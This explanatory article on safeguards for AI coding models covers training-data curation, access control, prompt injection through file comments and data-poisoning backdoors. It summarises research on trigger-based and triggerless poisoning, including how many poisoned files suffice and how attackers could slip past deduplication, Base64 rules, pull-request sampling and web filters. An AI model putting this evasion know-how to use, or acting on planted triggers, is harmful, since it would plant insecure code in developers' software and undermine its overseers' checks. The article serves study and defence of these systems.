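# Clean training data and access controls as safeguards for AI coding models

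## How a coding model gets its data and who can reach it

A coding model is a language model that writes, completes or edits software code. Some products, such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor, put one inside a code editor. Others, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, run from a developer's command line and take on whole tasks. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, describes how the field developed from early code-generation research to these tools. The models behind them learn from very large collections of code, much of it from public repositories. A repository holds a project's files and a record of every change to them. Anyone can create one on a host such as GitHub, and nobody vouches for its contents.

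Developers have two kinds of safeguard, which act at different points in a model's life. Data curation means choosing, filtering, deduplicating and cleaning material before training. Access control means restricting who or what can change the data, alter the model, read the repositories or use the model.

### From a repository to the training set

Suppose a hobbyist publishes the code of a small web shop. One file, login.py, looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed straight into a database query. A visitor can type database commands instead of a name, and the database will run them. This flaw, called SQL injection, is decades old. The hobbyist has also left a working database password near the top of the file. Security engineers call credentials such as passwords, API keys and access tokens "secrets".

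*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes in unusual detail how a coding model's training data was collected. The paper comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration, and notes that the makers of proprietary models do not disclose how they develop them. The team started from a September 2023 copy of Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and took the latest version of each GitHub project's main branch. They then removed commercial and copyleft code (copyleft licences require derived works to carry the same terms) but kept files with no licence, which can include code from hobbyists who never thought about licensing.

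The team then used simple rules to remove machine-generated files, data files and files with very little alphabetic text. To deduplicate the data, it grouped files whose text largely overlapped and kept one from each group, preferring files from projects that more users had starred. It used a detection model to find and blank out names, email addresses, keys and passwords. It also ran a virus scanner and deleted the files of developers who had asked to opt out.

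The redaction step should remove the password in login.py. The faulty query remains, because it is not a virus and none of these steps checks whether code is safe to run.

Redaction can also miss passwords. Filters are usually measured by precision (the share of flagged items that are truly bad) and recall (the share of bad items that the filter flags). If a redactor has high precision but low recall, little of what it removes is harmless, but it leaves most of the passwords in the data. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on the project's previous model, warns that the model might still produce personal data and that its training set might contain malicious code that no scan had caught.

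The remaining data goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which uses a broad corpus of text and code. The largest StarCoder2 model trained on 913 billion distinct tokens (fragments of words and code), going through them about four and a half times. For part of the material, the trainers cut a passage out of a file and had the model predict it from the text before and after, which is the same task as filling in code at a developer's cursor.

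The older kind of training corpus holds a single snapshot of each project. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, describes two newer kinds, one that holds every past version of every file and one that holds the edits themselves. Developers of coding models want the history because it shows how people change code. In Chopra's sample of active public projects, the history of a typical repository held the equivalent of 19 copies of its current code. If a hobbyist deletes a password from login.py, a corpus built from history can still pick it up from an earlier version.

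Coding models continue to learn from public code after pretraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a middle stage of training that uses whole repositories and merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accepted. The pull requests came only from projects with at least ten stars, a low bar. The next stage is fine-tuning, which uses a smaller, chosen dataset. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes starting this stage, too, with a large crawl of public GitHub projects, and reports that the raw data was too noisy to use directly and went through automated validation. Public code is also used in reinforcement learning, a form of later training in which the model attempts tasks and the trainers reward success. *CodeMidas* (2026), from a Xiaomi-led team, describes 5,545 such tasks built from 3,185 open-source codebases. An outsider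 who gets a change accepted into a modest project may therefore have a route into these later datasets, where each example makes up a larger share of the whole.

Private code can enter training data by a narrower route, through Copilot use. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has trained its models on what users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans type and receive, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. The data includes filenames and repository layouts, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on stored private repositories, but allows training on snippets from these users' Copilot sessions in them.

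Developers also keep training on old datasets. *EngGPT2* (2026) used part of StarCoderData, which reflects removal requests only up to February 9, 2023. BigCode kept processing requests for its main collection after that date, but a developer who asked in 2024 was too late to have code removed from StarCoderData.

### From the model to the editor, and into the repository

A programmer at another company now starts to write a login function. The editor sends the surrounding code to the model, which continues it with likely text. If enough of the training files contain code that pastes user input into queries, the suggested code may well do the same. Training leaves only adjusted numbers in the model (its parameters, or weights), not a copy of login.py in any ordinary sense, but a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data word for word. Researchers call this memorisation, and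 it could cause a password from one person's code to appear in a stranger's editor.

A coding agent is a coding model that can also read files, run commands and change repositories. It works in a loop in which the model picks an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Kuaishou's KwaiKAT team, describes a model trained to act on its own in this way inside real, executable repositories.

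login.py can also reach a model without being used for training. When somebody asks an agent to fix the web shop, the agent opens the file, and everything in it, including the comments, becomes part of the model's input. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, and the model follows them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces this weakness to a design in which data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel, so the model cannot reliably tell a developer's request from a sentence in a file.

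### What can go wrong

In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately places material, such as code, in a model's training data to change what the model does. The aim is often a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain cue, called the trigger, is present. A trigger could be a particular phrase in a comment. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, add that a poisoned model should perform about as well as a clean one on everything else, so that its owner does not grow suspicious. In triggerless poisoning, the attacker makes the model respond to ordinary requests with insecure code, without a special cue. Researchers measure both kinds by attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

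The hobbyist who wrote the query in login.py meant no harm. Static analysis (checking code for known faults without running it) has a fair chance of catching ordinary insecure code like this because nobody is trying to hide it, whereas an attacker can study the analyser and write code that evades it. But access controls have no attacker to block in this case, since the hobbyist had every right to publish the web shop's code.

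Training data can also contain sensitive material, which includes private code, secrets such as passwords, and exploit code (programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software). This material can be a risk even when nothing is wrong with it as code. A working password, for example, can let someone into a system, and a filter that looks for sloppy programming will miss a well-written exploit. Safeguards therefore have to identify sensitive material by what it is, whatever its quality.

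The problems above all come from the training data, whereas misuse can occur even when the model is sound. For example, someone who plans to rob an online shop could use the model to find a vulnerability in its site. The shop's owner could use the same skill to find and fix the vulnerability, and it would be hard to train a model that could help the owner but not the thief. That leaves the question of who should have access to the model.

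### Four kinds of access

Some of a developer's engineers can edit its stored training dataset directly. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends separate areas for preparing data and for training, each open only to those who need it. This is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. Anyone with a GitHub account can also add to the data indirectly, because next year's crawl will collect what they publish today. A company can restrict access to its own storage but not to GitHub, though it can keep track of provenance, the record of where a piece of data or a model came from and who has changed it.

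Changing a model means altering its trained parameters, or weights. Employees with access to the weights can do this, and customers of a fine-tuning service can do it to a lesser degree. Anyone can download and alter the weights of an open-weight model. An attacker may also tamper with such a model and offer it to others as a useful download. Fendley and colleagues reserve the term "model poisoning" for attacks that tamper with the training procedure itself and give the victim a finished model. In data poisoning, the victim does the training.

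Read access to repositories determines what a coding agent or editor assistant may open. Private code and secrets can leak out through the model, and hostile instructions in the repositories can reach it. OWASP advises giving data a model retrieves at run time the same protection as training data, because both influence what the model does. Agents usually have write access as well, and the changes they commit to public projects can become part of a future training set.

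Anyone with an account or a downloaded copy can use the model. A developer that runs the model as a service can set up tiered access, which gives users different capabilities depending on who they are.

### Where poisoning sits in the NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative models, which include coding models, it lists four goals: disrupting the service, making the system produce what the attacker wants (an integrity violation), extracting private information, and getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

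Data poisoning is an attack on the training stage, and Vassilev and colleagues class it as a supply chain attack, alongside model poisoning. Planting code so that a model recommends insecure software is an integrity violation, and they name insecure code suggestions as one possible result. Poisoning can also enable misuse, since an attacker might plant a phrase that later switches off a model's refusals.

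Indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instructions, is classed separately from data poisoning because it attacks a model in use rather than in training. The same hostile comment in login.py could count as poisoning if a crawler collects it for training, and as prompt injection if an agent reads it when opening the file.

The taxonomy's four attacker capabilities are control of training data, control of the model, control of resources that the model reads, and the ability to query the model. They correspond closely to the four kinds of access, except that resource control concerns who can alter a file, while an agent's reading permissions concern which files it may open. Two of the problems above fit the taxonomy badly. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that arise without an adversary, which rules out the hobbyist's query. Their misuse category covers users who break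 through restrictions, so it doesn't cover a criminal who puts a plain question to an unrestricted model.

### Which safeguard meets which risk

| Risk | What curation can do | What access control can do | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted code | Check provenance; search for poisoned files | Limit who can write to datasets and weights | Public repositories stay open to anyone |
| Ordinary insecure code | Static analysis before training | Almost nothing | The model can still write new faults of its own |
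| Secrets and private code | Find and remove them before training | Limit which repositories the model can read | Redaction before training misses secrets that an agent reads at work |
| Exploit code | Leave it out | Limit who may use the model | A capable model may work out an exploit it never saw |
| Hostile instructions read at run time | Nothing | Limit what an agent can read, change and run | A useful agent has to read some text from strangers |
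| Misuse of a sound model | Little | Tiered access | The developer cannot recall open-weight copies |

The "nothing" in the fifth row means that a company could train on flawless data, with every file traced and every secret removed, and its agent would still be vulnerable to a malicious sentence added to a project's instructions after training. The second row shows the limit of access controls, since locking down every account and server would not affect the hobbyist's query.

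## How planted code changes what a model writes

Suppose the hobbyist's web shop also has a profile page that greets each customer by name. The code takes the name from the database and places it in an HTML template. Flask, a popular Python toolkit for websites, does this with a function called render_template, which normally escapes the name, meaning it converts any characters a browser would read as code into plain text. A programmer can instead directly call Jinja2, the template engine that render_template uses. The page looks the same, but by default the name isn't escaped. If a customer has registered a script instead of a name, the script runs in the browser of anyone who opens the page, a flaw called cross-site scripting.

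Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, used this pair of calls to test whether an attacker could make a model write the unsafe one. Both calls do the same job, and many programmers would accept either from a code editor without checking it closely.

### Why a few files can be enough

A coding model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token. After each batch of training examples, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that came next in each example becomes more probable in similar contexts. After training on enough ordinary Flask projects, render_template is the most likely continuation where a page function returns its result. An attacker who wants the model to write an unsafe call there instead publishes files with that call in the same place. Training on those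 files makes the unsafe call more probable, because the procedure adjusts the parameters to predict the next token whether or not the code is safe.

A model's choice between the two calls depends mainly on the training files in which that choice comes up, and there may not be many. Adding a million physics simulations, which contain no page templates, would leave the odds about where they were. In the pool from which Yan and colleagues drew their clean data, 536 files used the safe function and only 10 made the unsafe direct call. They planted 140 files with the direct call in a fine-tuning set of 80,000. That is less than 0.2% of the set, but 14 times the number of files with the direct call in the whole clean pool and about a quarter of the number with the safe function.

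A trigger gives the attacker much more influence over what the model writes. In one version of the experiment, the planted unsafe files all contained a particular comment. Almost nobody else writes that comment, so nearly everything the model learns about what follows it comes from the attacker. Adding more clean code doesn't help, because clean code doesn't contain the comment. Another 20 planted files, which showed similar pages with the safe call, teach the model to keep writing safe code when the comment is absent.

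### From plain bait to disguised code

Schuster, Song and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020). They trained two code-completion models on 2,800 popular Python repositories. One used the design of GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters. The other used Pythia, an older type of neural network that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. They then trained both models again with planted files that contained poor encryption choices. Some files used ECB, a mode that encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption. Others used SSLv3, an obsolete protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of computation to turn a password into a key, which makes the password easier to guess.

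The team used 800 poisoned files for each bad choice. For ECB and SSLv3, they added 800 more that used the same software libraries normally, to keep the model accurate on everything else. They then trained one GPT-2 model on all of these files. Before the poisoning, ECB was never the model's top suggestion at the point where a programmer picks an encryption mode, and afterwards it always was. SSLv3 rose from the top suggestion in 2.2% of cases to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds rose from 0.6% to 77.4%. On ordinary completions, the model was about as accurate as a clean one. The same dose had less effect on Pythia, which has a different architecture. ECB was never its top suggestion, and SSLv3 was in 39.5% of cases.

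The attacker in this experiment can do nothing except publish files in public repositories that the model's developer later collects. Admitting only popular projects gives little protection, since 600 stars were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000 and several online services sell stars. The planted files had to be valid Python but did not have to run. This is triggerless poisoning, because the poison acts wherever a programmer picks an encryption mode.

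Schuster and colleagues also tried to target a single project, using text that appears throughout its files, such as a copyright line, as the trigger. After training on 3,000 bad and 3,000 good files, the GPT-2 model ranked ECB, an insecure encryption mode, as its first suggestion in 49.5% of the target's files, but also in 22.0% of files from other projects.

All these files had the insecure code in plain view, where a static analyser with the right rule can find it. *TrojanPuzzle* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) presents two attacks designed to hide it. The first, Covert, moves the insecure code into comments, which static analysers generally ignore but a model still learns from. The second, which shares the paper's title, also leaves out a revealing piece of the insecure code, so the complete version appears nowhere in the planted files. Those files instead teach the model to copy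 a word from the trigger text to a certain point in the code. When a programmer's own file contains the missing piece, the model copies it into place and completes the insecure call. In the template example, the missing piece was the word "render", which a programmer working on web pages is likely to have in the file already.

The disguise makes the attack much weaker. Yan and colleagues reran the earlier attacks under equal conditions on CodeGen, an open model with 350 million parameters, using a training set of 80,000 files, 160 of them planted. They took 40 real files, cut each off just before the template call, added the trigger and sampled ten completions per file. When the planted files held the insecure code in plain view, 154 to 162 of the 400 completions were insecure, depending on how many times the model had gone through the data. Covert produced 25 to 32 insecure completions and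 TrojanPuzzle 14 to 45, or at most 11%.

Simple precautions also defeat both attacks. A developer can remove the poison by stripping comments before training. Whatever the planted files look like, the code the model writes is visibly insecure, so a scanner that checks the output can catch it.

Yan and colleagues designed an attack, CodeBreaker, to work despite both precautions. It keeps the insecure call in the code itself and uses GPT-4 to rewrite it, without changing what it does, until scanners no longer flag it. The model then learns to write the rewritten version. With the trigger comment present, the two main variants produced 123 to 185 insecure completions out of 400, or 31% to 46%. Without it, they produced at most two. The poisoned models did as well as a clean one on a standard programming test. These figures are the best of three sampling settings, so they somewhat overstate the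 attack's success. The attack was also less specific to the trigger when the trigger was a line of code instead of a comment. In the worst case, 80 of 400 completions were insecure with no trigger present.

The CodeBreaker attacker can publish repositories and inflate their popularity, but does not know which scanners the victim uses. The victim fine-tunes an existing model on public code, as many companies do.

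Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024) returned to poisoning without a trigger in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*. They put increasing amounts of vulnerable code into the training data of several models that turn plain-English descriptions into code. They assumed an attacker who exploits developers who collect training data online without checking it. The attack's success depended strongly on the model's architecture and the share of poisoned examples, but hardly at all on the type of vulnerability. The pretrained models still wrote code that did what the description asked, so testing whether the code worked would not have revealed the attack. The lack of a trigger has a drawback for the attacker, since anyone who asks the model for the right kind of code can come across the flaw, but it also means the attacker doesn't have to get a cue into someone else's code editor.

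### Coding style as a trigger

An attacker can choose a comment as the trigger for a backdoor, but then some programmer has to type it, which is a serious obstacle. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the layout of the code as the trigger, which programmers supply without thinking about it. Many teams run an automatic formatter that imposes one set of rules for spacing and line breaks. Of the 100 most-starred Python repositories on GitHub, leaving out those without code or closed to contributions, 68% enforce a style on proposed changes. Tran and colleagues used the style of a formatter called Yapf because it was the easiest to tell from the others.

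Unlike the earlier attackers, theirs controls the whole training run but cannot change what the programmer types. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant for others to download. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, this is model poisoning, and curating the victim's own training data would not stop it.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as CodeGen. Tran and colleagues first trained it on about 100,000 real scripts in five styles, so that it learned to tell the styles apart. They then trained a separate copy for each of five weaknesses, using 13,638 to 32,706 samples per copy. Half of the samples were insecure code formatted with Yapf, and the rest were safe code formatted differently.

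They had a language model write these samples because real insecure code had worked poorly. When they fine-tuned a model on flawed scripts from a large public collection, the rate of input-validation flaws rose from 3.4% to 38.2%, but the rate of cross-site scripting flaws rose only from 0.5% to 2.3%. There were too few real scripts for some weaknesses, and the scripts varied too much in what they did. Accidental flaws like the hobbyist's query may therefore influence a model less, per file, than examples an attacker writes for the purpose.

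The results vary a great deal with the test. The table gives the percentage of completions with the intended weakness.

| Weakness | Trigger, machine-written scripts | Trigger, real scripts of a relevant kind | Trigger, random real scripts | No trigger, real scripts of a relevant kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 94.9 | 90.9 | 46.8 | 5.8 |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 87.6 | 64.8 | 29.8 | 5.4 |
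| Operating-system command injection | 93.0 | 80.9 | 30.8 | 3.6 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 | 9.5 |
| SQL injection | 67.2 | 35.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The headline figure of 95% comes from the machine-written scripts, which resemble the training samples. On random real scripts, the same model reached about half that rate, and the SQL injection attack almost disappeared. Part of the reason must be that a script that never uses a database has no place for a SQL injection. By that reasoning, the 83.2% for cross-site scripting is surprisingly high. It may mean that the poisoned model adds web-page code to scripts that had little to do with web pages, which a programmer might well notice.

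Tran and colleagues used CodeQL, a static analyser, both to pick the insecure training samples and to decide which completions counted as insecure. So, unlike CodeBreaker's output, the completions counted in these success rates are ones that a common scanner catches, and a programmer who ran CodeQL on the assistant's suggestions would have been warned.

The poisoning also did more damage than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a loss of less than 5% on two standard programming tests for the input-validation model, but in the detailed results that model's score fell from 85.4 to 80.0 on HumanEval and from 90.5 to 83.6 on MBPP. The SQL injection model dropped to 73.8 on HumanEval. A buyer who compared either model with the original would see the difference, but many people who download a model never make that comparison.

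### Count or share

An attacker can choose how many poisoned files to publish, but not how large the rest of the training set will be. If the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, it gets harder as the training set grows, and the biggest models are the safest because they train on the most data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) framed the problem this way and assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens.

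Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a training budget well, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team also trained the two smaller sizes with half and double the tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times.

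A poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a short trigger and ended in several hundred random tokens. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success.

With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and the rise in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. With 100 documents, it failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter models. The outcome was nearly the same even though the share was about 20 times larger in the smaller models.

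The next experiment deliberately varied the share of poisoned data. The team took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters (from the Pythia family, which is unrelated to Microsoft's Pythia) and continued its training with poison at between 0.1% and 5% of the data. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Runs with very different shares reached similar success rates after the same number of poisoned samples. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one adjustment, however much poison it contains.

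Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. An increase in the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples made little difference. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages, and success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at every dataset size they tried. For the Llama runs they fitted a formula, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples:

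success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^b))

Each additional poisoned sample multiplies the exponent by 0.86, so the exponent soon approaches zero and dataset size stops mattering. Under this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, but almost any curve through these points would barely change with dataset size.

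The required number of samples depends on the training settings, though. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, raised the number of samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A number that works on one developer's model could therefore be too small for another's just because their learning rates differ.

Later training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The switch to German faded slowly as the model trained on more clean text. In the Llama experiments, when all the poisoned samples came at the start, a long run of clean samples brought the success rate close to zero. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell below 30%, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The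 researchers had the advantage of knowing what the backdoor did. They also say they have not shown that a pretraining backdoor can survive the realistic later training a commercial model goes through.

The pretraining backdoors in these models produced gibberish or German, and the fine-tuning backdoors produced German or harmful answers. None produced vulnerable code. Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to plant because any random output counts as a success, whereas an insecure template call has to fit the surrounding program and look natural to a reader. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more samples, so it is not known whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a coding backdoor. The closest figure for code is CodeBreaker's 160 files, but Yan and colleagues ran their main template test at only one dataset size, so it can't show whether the number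 of poisoned files matters or their share of the dataset.

In *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues tried training a 7-billion-parameter model in a single stage, on the poisoned set mixed with the roughly 100,000 real scripts, before they settled on two stages. The attack had no effect, even though the mixture contained thousands of insecure samples, many times more than Souly's team needed. Tran and colleagues blame the imbalance between poisoned and clean samples. If they are right, the share of poisoned samples matters, which seems to conflict with Souly's result.

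There are reasons to be cautious about that explanation. A formatting style is a much fainter cue than an odd phrase, and a model that has not yet learned to detect it may average over the safe and insecure samples. The clean scripts also included the trigger style followed by ordinary code, which directly contradicted the poisoned samples, whereas the clean data in Souly's experiments hardly ever contained the trigger. The training run itself may also have failed. In most tests, the poisoned model's rates match the original's to within a tenth of a percentage point, with and without the trigger, and a model that had learned anything from more than 100,000 samples would normally differ a little more than that.

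A more recent paper measures poison by its share and finds that the share matters, but it asks about something else. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, published in September, study how much a model's general quality suffers as more of its pretraining data goes bad. They pretrained pairs of language models, one clean and one poisoned and otherwise alike, and compared their perplexity on clean text. If ε is the share of poison, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

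Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The constant C and the exponent a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The exponent is generally not a whole number. Halder and colleagues prove that if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison, ε, around a well-defined best solution, a should normally be 2, so halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter. They attribute fractional exponents instead to data in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner that limits the influence of these examples lets in less of the poison but also loses some of that information. The best compromise depends on the amount of poison, and this produces the fractional exponent.

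The paper derives an exact result for a simple statistical model, a form of linear regression, in which damage is proportional to the share of poison raised to an exponent. The exponent depends on q, a number that is lower when extreme examples are more common, and on the amount of data for each quantity the model has to learn. If the data and the model grow in proportion, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If data becomes plentiful before the model grows, it is 2 − 2/q. With q = 3, cutting the share of poison tenfold divides the damage by about 4 in the first case and about 22 in the second. This difference is what "regime-dependent" scaling means in the paper's subtitle. Extending the result to real language models requires an assumption that the paper presents as a hypothesis.

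These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues. Halder and colleagues state that they do not measure attack success, and they use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they want to see overall damage. A model with a backdoor can have almost the same perplexity on clean text as its clean twin and still break down when the trigger appears, as the 13-billion-parameter models did. Halder and colleagues also give each poisoned model the same token budget as its clean twin, so the number of poisoned tokens and their share rise together, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

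For backdoors with a distinctive trigger, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, though none of these experiments tested this on vulnerable code in pretraining. For overall quality, share is a sensible measure. Triggerless poisoning may well differ from a triggered backdoor because the clean data contains competing examples. Each ordinary Flask project added to the corpus, for instance, gives the model another example of render_template. Cotroneo and colleagues found that success rose with the share of poison, but adding poison to a training set of a fixed size also raises the count, so their result doesn't separate the two.

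### Why a larger clean corpus may not help

Souly's results suggest that adding clean code doesn't protect a model against a backdoor with a rare trigger. A larger crawl may even make things worse, since it draws on more repositories and gives an attacker more places to publish. The outcome depends on how many planted files remain after filtering, regardless of the size of the clean corpus. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 documents of the gibberish kind. A filter that catches 70% of them leaves 300, more than the 250 that were enough in every model Souly's team trained. A filter that catches 90% leaves 100, which was too few.

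By the same reasoning, small datasets deserve more suspicion than their size might suggest. In fine-tuning, a few dozen poisoned samples were enough to change what a model writes, and the later stages of training use some data from projects with small followings. A developer can at least have people read a dataset of several thousand samples, but a pretraining corpus is too large for that.

Extra clean data probably helps against triggerless poison, provided it contains the choice that the attacker is trying to change. For example, a few hundred more well-written web applications might make a model more likely to choose the safe template call, but more physics simulations will not.

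## Choosing sources and what survives ordinary curation

The developer's filters determine whether 300 or 100 of an attacker's 1,000 planted files remain. The Stack v2, the code collection used to train the StarCoder2 models, is a useful example because Lozhkov and colleagues published its filtering rules, including the thresholds. Most of the rules deal with messy data, licences or the wishes of the people who wrote the code. Only the malware scan is meant to catch files written to do harm.

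### The Stack v2, step by step

The team began with archived copies of all GitHub repositories. The paper mentions no minimum number of stars and no check on the owner, so a repository from a week-old account was as eligible as a famous project. Public records gave no licence for 97% of the repositories. For these, the team ran a tool that finds licence text and applied the result to the files around it. An attacker can pass this check by adding a permissive licence or by leaving the licence out, since the team kept unlicensed files.

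Deduplication is a bigger obstacle. The team's software cut each file into short overlapping sequences and compared the sets. It aimed to treat two files as near-duplicates if they shared at least 70% of all the distinct sequences in the pair. For two files of equal length, about 82% of each file's sequences have to match. Someone who uploads the same poisoned file 250 times therefore ends up with one copy in the corpus. But a language model can easily write 250 different page functions around the same unsafe call, and deduplication would keep them all. Developers deduplicate to avoid wasting training on repeats and to reduce memorisation, and it works well for those purposes.

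The quality rules set limits such as a maximum of 100,000 lines per file and a minimum of 25% letters. Another rule removed files with large blocks of encoded data, but it ignored Base64 strings (a common encoding) of fewer than 64 characters. It can therefore miss disguised code, since an attacker needs only 20 characters to encode a 15-letter function name.

These rules removed few Python files. Of 56.93 million deduplicated Python files, 56.19 million, or almost 99%, ended up in the training data for the largest model. HTML fell from 90.23 million files to 5.23 million, partly because the team required a minimum amount of visible text and partly because it capped the total size. The HTML rules do not hinder an attacker who wants a model to write unsafe Python.

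Fifteen volunteers looked at some of the data to decide which file types were worth including. They inspected about 1,000 file extensions and rejected 130, skipping the languages that the project had already reviewed for its previous model.

The team scanned for malware with ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner, and an extra set of signatures (patterns taken from known malware). It left out signatures with a high risk of false alarms, so the scan flags fewer clean files but may miss more malware. The scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%. It would not flag an unsafe template call, which matches none of these signatures. The team did not scan the documentation it collected from websites.

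Finally, the team removed 22,066 files at the request of 91 users and organisations. An attacker has no reason to ask.

The team filtered pull requests separately, dropping those that came from bots and those that nobody had approved or merged. Approval is good evidence when someone other than the attacker owns the repository, but an attacker who owns it can approve anything. To keep the data varied, the team then sampled a smaller share of pull requests from busier repositories. A repository's only eligible pull request had an 80% chance of being kept, while a repository with more than 1,000 contributed about 100. This limits what one large repository can contribute, but it favours an attacker who spreads pull requests across many small ones. About 313 repositories with one eligible pull request each would leave about 250 in the corpus.

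### Comments planted on web pages

Nobody has measured how many deliberately planted files get through the Stack v2 process, but there is a careful estimate for web text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses software to post comments on strangers' web pages and hopes that a crawler will collect them. The paper introduces a method called HALFLIFE, which splits the chance of success into three parts:

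P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

To estimate P(injectable), the chance that a page allows comments, Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for signs of commenting software. They found such signs on 3.4% of the pages.

P(captured) is the chance that a comment on such a page remains after the developer's software reduces the page to plain text. To estimate this without posting anything on live sites, the team replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted ones, which averaged 37.5 words, and ran a standard text extractor. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

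P(not filtered) is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The team used the filters from Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Rules on length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English let through 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier let through 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% of the pages passed all three. Deduplication made no difference.

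About 0.13% of the pages an attacker tries would reach the corpus (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055). In Souly's experiments, 250 documents were enough for the gibberish backdoor, and an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many in. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

Most of the 190,000 attempts would fail because the page has no comment section, which software can detect without posting anything. If an attacker posts only on pages that have one, 250 documents take about 6,300 comments. But many sites require an account, and only 23% of the pages with comments in the paper's breakdown had forms open to anyone. An attacker using only those forms would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find enough.

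The true success rate is probably lower than 0.13%, because the planted comments replaced real ones already on the page when the crawler arrived and so never had to get past a spam filter or a moderator. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that fewer pages may be open to attack than they estimate, since they could not see the protections on a site's server.

The wording of the comment made little difference. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. When the team had GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived, the survival rate did not significantly improve. The filters evaluate the whole page, and a 37-word comment is usually a small part of it, so the attacker's success depends mostly on the quality of a page someone else wrote.

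Advertisements failed completely as a way to get an attacker's text into the corpus. An advertiser can also put text on strangers' pages, but the advert usually loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts. The team found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most adverts appeared inside separate frames, which the text extraction doesn't reach. The little text outside the frames came from the advertising platforms' own software.

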